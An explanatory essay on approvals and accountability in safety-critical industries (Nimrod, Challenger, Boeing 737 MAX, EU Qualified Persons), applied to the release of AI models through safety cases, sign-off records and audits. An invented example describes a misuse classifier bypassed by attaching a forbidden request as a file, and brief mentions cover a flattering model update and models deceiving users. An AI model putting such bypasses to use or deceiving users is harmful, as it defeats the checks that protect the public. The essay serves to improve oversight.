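The ministry team signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed without reading any of them, after sending someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

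The file recorded agreement between a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser, but that agreement rested on BAE's opinion alone, which was incomplete. The ministry team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, while that work was still going on, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

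The people most likely to object, those who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, were not at the meetings. None of them had helped to draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Those who did work on it widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The ministry was also trying to cut its support costs by 20 per cent in five years, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one of the review's chapters, describes how safety "slipped off the top of the agenda".

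BAE at first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The next day, it accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). The source of the fuel is somewhat uncertain because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. That conclusion is fairly strong for a counterfactual, because the hazard was already on BAE's list.

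An auditor who checked only for approvals would have found no problem with the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. A witness to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly complained that railway auditors would "chase paper trails" without asking whether the safety case was adequate.

In another speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said the complexity of the ministry's organisation, rules and safety processes made it hard to tell who was accountable for what. He still identified eight people at the three organisations, by their posts, as primarily responsible for the failures of the safety case. Army Technology reported that George Baber, the leader of the ministry's team, acknowledged at the inquest that there were mistakes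 in the hazard assessment. An inquiry with two years and access to the records can therefore work out which of the many people involved were responsible, but only after the deaths.

### Challenger and the signature from Utah

To approve a shuttle launch, NASA first had contractors certify in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers endorsed those certificates, and the results went up to the programme manager and finally to the associate administrator in Washington. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger's last flight.

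Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, sealed their joints with rubber O-rings. Hot gas had damaged them on several flights. After one such case in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, a formal warning that somebody had to resolve or waive. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, waived it six times in a row. He and Thiokol's Joseph Kilminster then endorsed the boosters as ready for Challenger on 15 January 1986. Neither that endorsement nor the certificate Thiokol had issued six days earlier mentioned the O-rings.

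The Presidential Commission found that the two most senior managers in the chain knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, although Mulloy had testified that everyone at NASA knew about the problem. Several inches of readiness paperwork did not mention the O-rings, so an executive who read every page would not have learned about the most dangerous fault in the vehicle.

On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would fall far below anything they had tested for. On a conference call at 5:45 that afternoon, they said they thought NASA should delay. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, understood this as a recommendation to delay and thought the programme manager should know. His colleague Stanley Reinartz thought the engineers had raised questions that needed more study, and decided not to tell the programme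 manager.

The engineers put their objection in writing for a second call at 8:45. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Mulloy and a colleague attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay. A senior vice-president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement.

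NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it over. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call, but the launch went ahead, and word of his refusal did not reach the people at the top.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven crew members. The senior managers who authorised the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still opposed it. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

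The managers on the call had a better argument than this account may suggest. The engineers' charts showed damage on a warm flight as well as a cold one, so temperature did not obviously explain it. But the charts left out the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer, and on all 4 of the colder ones. Comparing those figures would have made it much harder to call the evidence inconclusive, as Kilminster's fax did.

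The engineers later complained that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when a contractor normally had to show that its rocket was safe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed their rules and had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal. If she was right, an extra signature from someone with the same experience would have added little.

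### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but it lets some manufacturers' employees, who remain on the company's payroll, check much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were known as authorised representatives. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to the company.

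Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Many pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about this but did not tell the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff proposed not describing MCAS as a new function to anyone outside the company, partly because calling it new could mean more certification work and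 pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the proposal.

Boeing also changed the design after people had formed opinions of it. In 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 before. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that the FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual did not know about these changes, so their approval was based on a weaker system than the one airlines received.

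In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures measure perceptions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even one anxious reviewer in ten would be a serious problem if that reviewer were responsible for the flight controls.

The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do without delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was broadly effective and should continue.

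Congress kept the delegation of certification work to people at manufacturers but changed the terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it at a manufacturer. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer can face a civil penalty for interfering with such a person's work. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can control a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings. MCAS had depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

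An expert panel set up under the Act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management, which reduced the scope for interference. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. This kind of retaliation is harder to regulate than open intimidation because a slightly smaller raise is difficult to detect.

### One signature for each batch of medicine

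The EU relies on a named individual to release medicines. Every licensed manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person (QP), and may not sell a batch until a QP has certified that the company made and tested it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. The current version of Annex 16 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, in effect since April 2016, sets out what a QP must ensure before signing.

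A QP normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, followed by two years' practical experience at a licensed manufacturer. Longer courses reduce the experience required. QPs must also understand the products and processes they certify, so a specialist in tablets would have to learn about vaccines before certifying them.

Annex 16 requires QPs to make sure personally that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements and that the batch is in the register. They can delegate the much longer list of checks on ingredients, suppliers, production records and test results. QPs remain responsible for making sure that those checks happen, and need continuing assurance that they can rely on the company's quality system.

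The same applies to audits. A QP in Ireland can rely on an outside auditor's inspection of a factory in India, but should know about any finding with a critical impact on quality before certifying the batches concerned. QPs also have some discretion. If a machine stops unexpectedly for an hour, the QP can still certify the batch, provided it meets its registered specifications and the company has assessed the effect of the stoppage. But the QP can't waive those specifications, for example by certifying tablets that contain too little of the drug.

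The company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety and effectiveness, while the QP is responsible for ensuring that each batch was properly made and checked. National authorities can bring disciplinary proceedings against a QP who neglects those duties, and can suspend the QP during the proceedings.

American rules give a similar power to a department.

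| | EU Qualified Person | US quality unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a batch | A named individual on the manufacturer's licence | A unit of one or more people, as the company decides |
| Qualifications | Specified degree subjects and experience | Suitable education, training and experience |
| Main power | No sale without the QP's certificate | Can approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished batches |
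| Personal consequences | Professional discipline or suspension | None specific to the unit's members; executives can face prosecution |

Requiring the licence to name the QPs addresses the weakness that Thiokol's managers exploited. If a QP refuses to sign, the company can't turn to any willing vice-president, though it can list several QPs and may still find a more agreeable one. American rules make it easier to share the work among specialists, and a unit can keep working when one person is ill. But an outsider may find it harder to tell who decided to release a particular batch.

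It is unclear which arrangement produces safer medicines. The same factories often supply both markets, so differences in quality between Europe and America would be weak evidence about the two forms of approval. Quality units' missing or neglected procedures are among the faults American inspectors cite most often in drug factories. That could mean many units are weak, or that missing procedures are easy to spot. QPs have a different problem, since they work for the manufacturer or under contract to it, and may certify goods from factories on another continent that they seldom visit.

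Both arrangements failed to catch contamination in valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure. In 2018, regulators learned that many batches contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer. The NDMA had formed after a Chinese supplier changed its process in 2012. QPs and quality units had been releasing contaminated batches for years because the routine tests did not cover NDMA.

### Which of these lessons fit AI

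The simplest practice to borrow is for each approver to state what they examined themselves and what they relied on others for. QinetiQ could hardly have signed off if the form had required it to list the BAE reports it had read. In the invented hacking test, a safety lead might write that they had read the logs from all 40 tasks but had relied on the engineers' description of which tools customers would get. The chief executive would then know which assumption nobody had checked. Writing such a statement takes a few minutes and doesn't require an agreed method of testing AI.

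Stopping managers from bypassing a refusal is almost as easy. A company can list who may sign for a given model, and require that any refusal go to the person who accepts the risk, with the reasons in the reviewer's own words. A manager's summary isn't a safe substitute for those words, because people can hear the same objection differently, as Reinartz and Lovingood did on the same call. For the same reason, earlier waivers should be listed with the approval. If a chief executive learned that staff had waived the same safeguard for six releases in a row, they would probably ask why it was still in the policy.

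Frequent releases are a smaller obstacle to sign-off than they seem. Leading AI models appear every few months, whereas the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, so a developer that copied the Nimrod's paperwork would fall far behind. But a busy Qualified Person (QP) may certify several batches of medicine a week, because regulators have already approved the manufacturing process and the tests, and the QP mainly has to confirm that the company followed them.

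An AI developer could use someone like a QP for minor updates, to confirm that customers will get the version the testers examined, that it passed a fixed set of tests, and that someone investigated anything unexpected. A new and more capable model is closer to a new drug, which needs clinical trials and a regulator's authorisation before a QP is involved. Nobody has an accepted equivalent of clinical trials for testing whether a model will deceive its users. A signature could still identify who made the judgement, but it could not provide the same assurance as a QP's certificate. The worst danger may also be one that the tests don't cover, as with valsartan.

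Safety cases are meant to address this by having developers argue for safety in whatever way suits the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. The system counts as unsafe unless the argument is convincing, which is the rule Thiokol's engineers thought NASA had abandoned. The Nimrod's safety case also had an author, a reviewer and a decision-maker, but separating these roles does little good if the reviewer doesn't read the case.

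Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Aviation engineers make design decisions throughout development to reduce dangers, and the safety case explains those decisions. AI researchers often start the safety case when the model is finished and treat the model as safe because testers found nothing wrong, but Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are not safe merely because they don't crash during tests.

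This criticism is useful for reviewers. A safety lead who had asked how OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o update would have had reason to doubt the favourable user trial. But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because AI developers can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its training nearly as confidently as engineers can calculate how a wing will bend. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous future systems. Records of training decisions would help reviewers ask better questions, but probably wouldn't prove that a system is safe.

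Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining, because early decisions affect later dangers. This objection might apply to OpenAI's safety cases for training runs. But a separate case gives somebody something to approve before the run begins. A sensible compromise would be to carry its assumptions and unresolved doubts into the release case, so that the release reviewers can take them into account.

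They also found that some AI safety cases don't explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. In one example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results. The hacking test is missing a reason to think that a model with only a chat window behaves like one that can run code. A reviewer who asks for that reason in writing may find the flaw without repeating the test.

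A safety case can also encourage its authors to collect only favourable evidence. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on developers' thinking and would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. Haddon-Cave similarly called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, and wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for reasons why an aircraft might be unsafe.

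The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, "risk case", according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), a body formed after the review. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers who want a risk case alongside each safety case, because the defence ministry had considered and rejected the method. But rejecting a name is weak evidence against the idea behind it. An AI developer could keep the ordinary safety case and also pay a capable person to spend a week writing the best case against release. A tired reviewer would probably find that easier to use than another 100 pages arguing for release.

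Approvals should also lapse when the system changes, which would have helped with MCAS. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training up to a set amount. Beyond those limits, the developer must prepare a new case. The limits should cover access too, because a model that could only advise a user last month may be able to send emails and run programs this month without further training.

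It is uncertain how much safety cases contribute to safety. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, partly because serious accidents are too rare to compare easily, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. An AI developer could gather some evidence by testing its reviewers on safety cases with planted faults, and a reviewer who approves a case with 40 per cent of its hazards still open should not sign off the next one.

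## How can several people approve and someone still be answerable?

Several people can approve an audit report and still leave it clear who must answer for the result. For this to work, each must vouch for something different, and one named person must accept the remaining risk. Companies often collect several signatures on a single verdict instead, which makes it hard to decide whom to blame if the verdict is wrong.

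### Five people and a missed flaw

Suppose the engineers in the invented company retrain the misuse classifier and the auditors test it again. The new version blocks 96 per cent of forbidden requests, so the draft report rates it satisfactory. This time the company wants the safety lead and the compliance officer to approve the report itself, alongside the head of audit, and both do. The chief executive then opens the model to new customers. Three weeks later, one of them gets working attack code by attaching the request as a text file to a harmless message, because the classifier doesn't read attachments.

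At least five people could have prevented this. An engineering manager gave the auditors a month-old list of the ways customers can send text to the model, and it left out attachments. The head of audit didn't check the list. The safety lead knew about attachments but assumed the auditors had tested them. The compliance officer read only the summary because the full report arrived two hours before the deadline, which the chief executive had set.

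### Whom to blame

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the group, and argued for judging each official's own part. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens also considered holding the organisation itself responsible, as if it were a person.

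The chief executive is partly to blame, because the deadline was a bad decision, but had no reason to know about the old list. If a boss accepts all the blame, the inquiry may end before anyone discovers the list. Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for other responsible people often stops there.

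Punishing the company has practical advantages, since the company can compensate the victims and change its procedures. Within the company, though, blaming the group treats all five people as equally guilty or excuses them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* says that blaming a group can be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm, but that never blaming groups may make it harder to prevent harm that is the work of many people. Thompson accepted fines for organisations and objected only to stopping there. The penalties in the US state laws on advanced AI fall on the developer, so the company would be left to work out what each of the five did wrong.

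Thompson (2017) argued in *Designing Responsibility* that an individual can be blamed only if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A lenient reading of these conditions would excuse almost anyone in a large organisation, so Thompson spent much of his effort examining the excuses.

The compliance officer might argue that a deputy would have signed instead. Thompson replies that the deputy could say the same about the next person, so the excuse would clear everyone. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same. The officer might also plead that the deadline left no choice. Thompson compares officials in this position to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship but still makes a decision. Even with the deadline, the officer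 could have signed with a note saying that they had read only the summary.

If the chief executive says they did not foresee a particular mistake, Thompson would ask only whether they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. A two-hour deadline creates such an incentive.

How investigators describe the outcome also matters. None of the five caused "a cyberattack" in any simple sense, but the manager supplied an old list and the head of audit didn't check its date. Incident reviews are often less specific. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Thompson complained that phrases in its report such as "information was not shared" left readers unable to tell whose job needed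 to change. An AI company would have the same problem if its review concluded only that the audit had not covered attachments.

Computers give people further excuses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996 and revisited them with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in 2022. Besides many hands, the barriers are treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. In the invented case, the engineers could call the gap a bug, and a spokesperson could say that the classifier had failed. Both statements would be true, but neither would help the company find the old list.

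Judging each person separately seems the best of these answers, although Thompson acknowledged that it has a limit. An out-of-date list is a small fault compared with a working attack, and even the five faults together seem smaller than the harm. He therefore wanted organisations to make named people responsible in advance for watching how decisions are made and for fixing a weak process or recommending changes to it. If the engineering manager had supplied old lists for three earlier audits, the person with this duty would have to explain why nobody had fixed the problem.

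Such overseers need to be independent and know the organisation well. Thompson noticed that these requirements conflict, because much of the best information comes from friendly colleagues. He also admitted the irony that his remedy for having too many people involved is to add more, with more precisely defined duties.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame went to operators who had worked with confusing instruments.

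Elish was writing about operators, but the idea fits some approvers too. The compliance officer signed the report and is easier to replace than the classifier or the chief executive. They had neither the training to find the flaw nor the time to read about the tests. It would be fair to criticise the officer for signing without disclosing how little they had read, but unfair to treat them as the person who let the attack happen.

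The night-shift worker who reviews serious alerts is even more exposed to unfair blame. If the classifier never read the file, that worker would have had no alert to review. A company can guard against this kind of scapegoating by first establishing what a person could have known and stopped, and only then considering punishment.

### When having to answer improves judgement

Having to justify a decision does not always improve a reviewer's judgement. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how people reached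 their judgement.

Under other conditions, accountability can make people defensive. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views towards it. If they have already taken a position, they look for reasons why they were right. A safety lead who has told colleagues that the classifier is ready, and knows that the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday, faces both pressures. The same person would probably read the evidence more critically if they knew from the start that a specialist from outside the project would question them about it.

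Later experiments suggest that judging people on how they reached a decision does not always improve their decisions. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that people accountable for their process did better than people accountable for results on simple tasks, where each clue counted separately. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as it often does in safety reviews. For example, a low hacking score is much more reassuring for a model that will have only a chat window than for one that will run code.

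Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters accountable for results were more accurate than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time, but those accountable for process shared knowledge more effectively. Tournament forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, while safety leads rarely get that feedback on rare catastrophes. So it seems sensible to judge reviewers on results where failures are frequent, and on their reasoning where failures are rare.

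### Four ways to combine approvals

Under joint approval, everyone must sign the same verdict. Alternatively, a committee can vote, one person can decide with advice from the others, or each reviewer can have a separate veto over one matter, such as technical safety or legal compliance.

| | Missed flaws | Delay | Clarity of blame | Ease of override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Few, if each reviewer can find the flaw and checks independently | As long as the slowest reviewer takes | Poor, because everyone signed the same verdict | Hard, unless the company can replace a signer |
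| Committee vote | More, because a majority can outvote the one person who noticed | Time to gather and brief the members | Poor, especially if nobody records the votes | Moderate; executives need to persuade only a majority |
| Advice to one decider | Depends on how often the decider ignores correct warnings | Usually short | Good | Easy |
| Separate vetoes | Few within each holder's field; flaws between fields may get through | Potentially long | Good when someone blocks a release, weaker when nobody does | Hard, unless a higher body can overrule the veto |

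The US government generally has one person approve each of its own computer systems. Under SP 800-37, a guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2018, a senior "authorising official" decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable and is accountable for that decision. The official first receives an assessment of the system's security and privacy controls and a plan for fixing known weaknesses. If the system handles personal data, the agency's senior privacy official reviews these documents before the decision.

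An authorising official can delegate much of the preparation to a representative, but not the decision or the signature. The authorisation can include conditions and an end date, or continue as long as regular monitoring supports it. NIST also allows several officials to accept a risk jointly. This can make sense if two agencies share a system, but then neither alone answers for the decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* likewise leaves the decision to one person, who can ignore good advice. Suppose two advisers each miss 20 per cent of flawed releases, independently of each other, so that at least one objects to 96 per cent of them. If the decider overrules a quarter of those objections, 28 per cent of flawed releases go ahead, compared with 20 per cent under a single reviewer who has a veto and the same miss rate. The two advisers do better only if the decider overrules fewer than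 one in six of their correct objections.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wants vetoes instead. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he proposed that OpenAI's preparedness team, safety advisers, leaders and board should all have to sign off before the company makes a risky release or continues developing a model past a checkpoint. Members could disagree without using a veto, but each group would have a "big red button" to stop everything in an emergency until people had considered the problem properly. He repeated the proposal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, after OpenAI's revised rules left the final decision with its leadership.

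Mowshowitz argued that vetoes would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could only advise. That may be too optimistic, since Thiokol's managers overrode their own engineers. A veto would have helped only if the engineers had held it and no manager could have used it on their behalf.

Vetoes can also block sound releases. If four reviewers each independently block 10 per cent of sound releases, together they block about 34 per cent. If they save their vetoes for grave cases and each blocks only 2 per cent, the total falls to about 8 per cent, but they will probably let more flawed releases through as well. A reviewer with a veto can also hold up a release by not responding.

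A less obvious objection to a veto is that it affects who gets the job. An executive who wants fast launches may give a post with a veto to someone agreeable. A more perceptive person might notice more problems and persuade colleagues to fix them, even without a veto.

For a release that could do serious harm, a reasonable compromise is to let one named person decide, but allow either the safety lead or the compliance officer to delay the release for five working days by giving written reasons. The directors would read the objection in the reviewer's own words and could end the delay or extend it. This works much like Mowshowitz's red button, but a reviewer can't stop a release by staying silent, and the chief executive can't dismiss an objection before the directors have seen it. The directors should also approve both reviewers' appointments, or an executive could still fill the posts with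 people unlikely to object.

### A sign-off record for the missed flaw

The table shows what the three reviewers of the retrained classifier might have written if the company had asked each for a separate statement. Each reviewer fills in a column before seeing the others', because a second reviewer who knows the first one's conclusion tends to check less independently. The form also includes a question about recent changes to the product.

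| | Head of audit | Safety lead | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The evidence supports a block rate of 96 per cent | The test requests resemble those of a capable attacker | The test result supports the published claim of at least 95 per cent |
| Evidence read | All test results and the auditors' notes | The full report and 80 of the 600 test conversations | The published policy and the report's summary |
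| Limits | Took the list of ways to send text from the engineers; it is dated 20 April | Left it to the auditors to cover attachments, which customers have had since 10 May | Cannot judge the design of the tests; had two hours |
| Dissent | None | Would wait two more weeks before admitting new customers | Wanted time to read the full report |

A reader has to compare columns to find the flaw. The first two together show that the auditors worked from a list made before customers had attachments, and that the safety lead was relying on the auditors to have tested attachments. An engineer could settle the matter in ten minutes by sending the model a file. The record would be less useful if the safety lead had forgotten about attachments, so the engineers should also answer the question about recent changes.

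The reviewers then read one another's statements and discuss them. They can add dated corrections, but the originals stay in the record. The head of audit issues the report whether or not the other two agree with it, as the profession's standards require. The chief executive receives the report with their statements and records a decision about the remaining risk on a separate page.

Suppose the engineers extend the classifier to attachments and it passes a new test. The chief executive might then write: "I accept the risk that about 4 per cent of forbidden requests will get through, for new and existing customers. I am not waiting the two weeks the safety lead wanted, because the new test covers the main reason for waiting." The directors would then have a specific decision to question, and the chief executive could not easily claim later that the safety lead had approved the launch date.

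The acceptance ends after six months, or sooner if the company changes the model or the classifier, gives customers a new way to send text, or measures a block rate below 95 per cent. Mowshowitz similarly argued that OpenAI's tests can clear a model only for stated conditions of use. Someone outside the product team checks the acceptance's conditions every week. If the acceptance ends before the chief executive renews it, the company shuts out the new customers until the chief executive decides again. JPMorgan's conditional approval of its risk model had no such automatic end.

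### How the record compares with proposals for outside audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make similar proposals for audits by outsiders. They consider a company's own auditors too dependent on it to provide credible assurance by themselves. Under their plan, an audit report would include what the auditors examined and left out, their conclusions, reservations and reasoning, and how much confidence readers can have in the result. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, even if specialist firms did parts of it.

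They also think lead auditors may need to sign their findings, partly to stop a firm from putting its name on work that somebody else did. They point to research that found signatures improved financial audits, although the wider evidence on naming auditors is mixed.

The missed flaw is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a company or system as if it represented the whole. One kind is configuration drift, in which the company changes a tool, filter or setting, so the version auditors tested no longer matches the one customers use. Another is portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine the best-known model and miss a riskier one that only the company's staff use. The invented record helps with configuration drift, but it covers only one classifier and doesn't address portfolio blindness.

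To limit configuration drift, Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state their conditions explicitly and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance about once or twice a year, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. A company can decide this fairly easily for one classifier, but much less easily for a model that people use in thousands of ways.

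They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. A very rough estimate of the cost is $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, read its release checklists and decision records, and interview staff to check whether practice matches policy. This might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

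Sign-off records would be useful evidence at the second level. An auditor could ask the safety lead about the 80 conversations they claimed to have read, or check the access logs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about information the company withholds without adequate justification, as financial auditors sometimes do. Internal auditors could apply the same rule to a department that won't hand over its logs.

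At set points, the company could correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, and the auditors would record its responses. But the proposal is mainly about what outsiders can reasonably believe about a developer. Even after an excellent outside audit, someone inside the company would still need to accept the risk that the auditors described.

### Delay, box-ticking, scapegoats and lawyers

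Each separate statement takes perhaps an hour to write once the reviewer has read the evidence. Separate statements can also save time, because reviewers don't have to wait for one another. Two three-day reviews take three days in parallel instead of six in sequence. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to delay releases far more than audits of governance would, because auditors may have to rerun tests before a release. For minor updates, a company could use a shorter form and one reviewer.

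Box-ticking is a more serious risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside auditing could turn into a checklist exercise, and a sign-off form is even more prone to this. After a few months, a busy safety lead might paste in the limits from the previous release. A director could discourage this by picking a few records each quarter and asking the signers what they read. Reviewers who know from the start that they might be asked would face the kind of informed questioning that Lerner and Tetlock found most useful.

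Detailed records could also make scapegoating easier, because investigators can attach a name to every gap. In the attachments case, the safety lead's honest note would be the most incriminating line in the record. If the company punished the lead for it, the next lead would leave that box empty. The company should therefore promise not to punish honest mistakes that fall within the limits a signer disclosed, and discipline only people who lie about what they read or ignore clear evidence. People often confuse responsibility with legal liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A safety lead can be required to explain a decision to the directors without being liable for damages.

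Lawyers may still advise reviewers to write less, since a court could order the company to hand over its records and an unresolved objection would look bad after an accident. But a narrow statement is easier to defend than a broad one. A compliance officer who wrote "I cannot judge the design of the tests" is safer than one who signed a page declaring the model safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit can also help show that a company took reasonable care before anything went wrong.

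Some companies send sensitive reviews through their lawyers to keep them confidential. In the United States, this can protect legal advice, but it generally doesn't protect the underlying facts. If asked under oath, the company would still have to admit that nobody had tested attachments. Lawyers can reasonably ask reviewers to stick to facts and avoid speculating about liability, but they should not remove an objection before the person who accepts the risk has read it.

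### Measuring whether it works

A company can count how often the person who decides overrules a reviewer and track what happens afterwards. Suppose the reviewers raise 20 objections in a year, the chief executive overrules 8, and 3 of those 8 later prove correct. The directors should ask about those three. They will find it harder to learn whether the other 12 objections were right, because the company delayed or changed those releases. If reviewers raise no objections all year, the directors can't tell from an override rate of zero whether the chief executive listens.

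The number of findings still open at approval is easier to interpret when reported with their severity and age. Six minor findings from last week may be harmless, whereas one serious finding that has stayed open through four releases probably means that nobody intends to fix it. The auditors should rate the severity, since a manager could otherwise make the figure look better by calling everything minor.

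A company should also track how long each reviewer had the full report before signing, and how many acceptances it kept relying on after they should have lapsed. Either number would have revealed a problem in the invented company or at JPMorgan before any harm was done. None of these figures should affect the reviewers' pay, because a reviewer who loses money whenever the chief executive overrules an objection will soon stop objecting.

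A director could test answerability by choosing an old approval at random and giving the file to someone who had no part in it. That person should be able to work out within an hour who accepted the risk, what they knew and which objections they overruled. If two people read the same file and disagree about who accepted the risk, the company should fix the record before it approves the next release.
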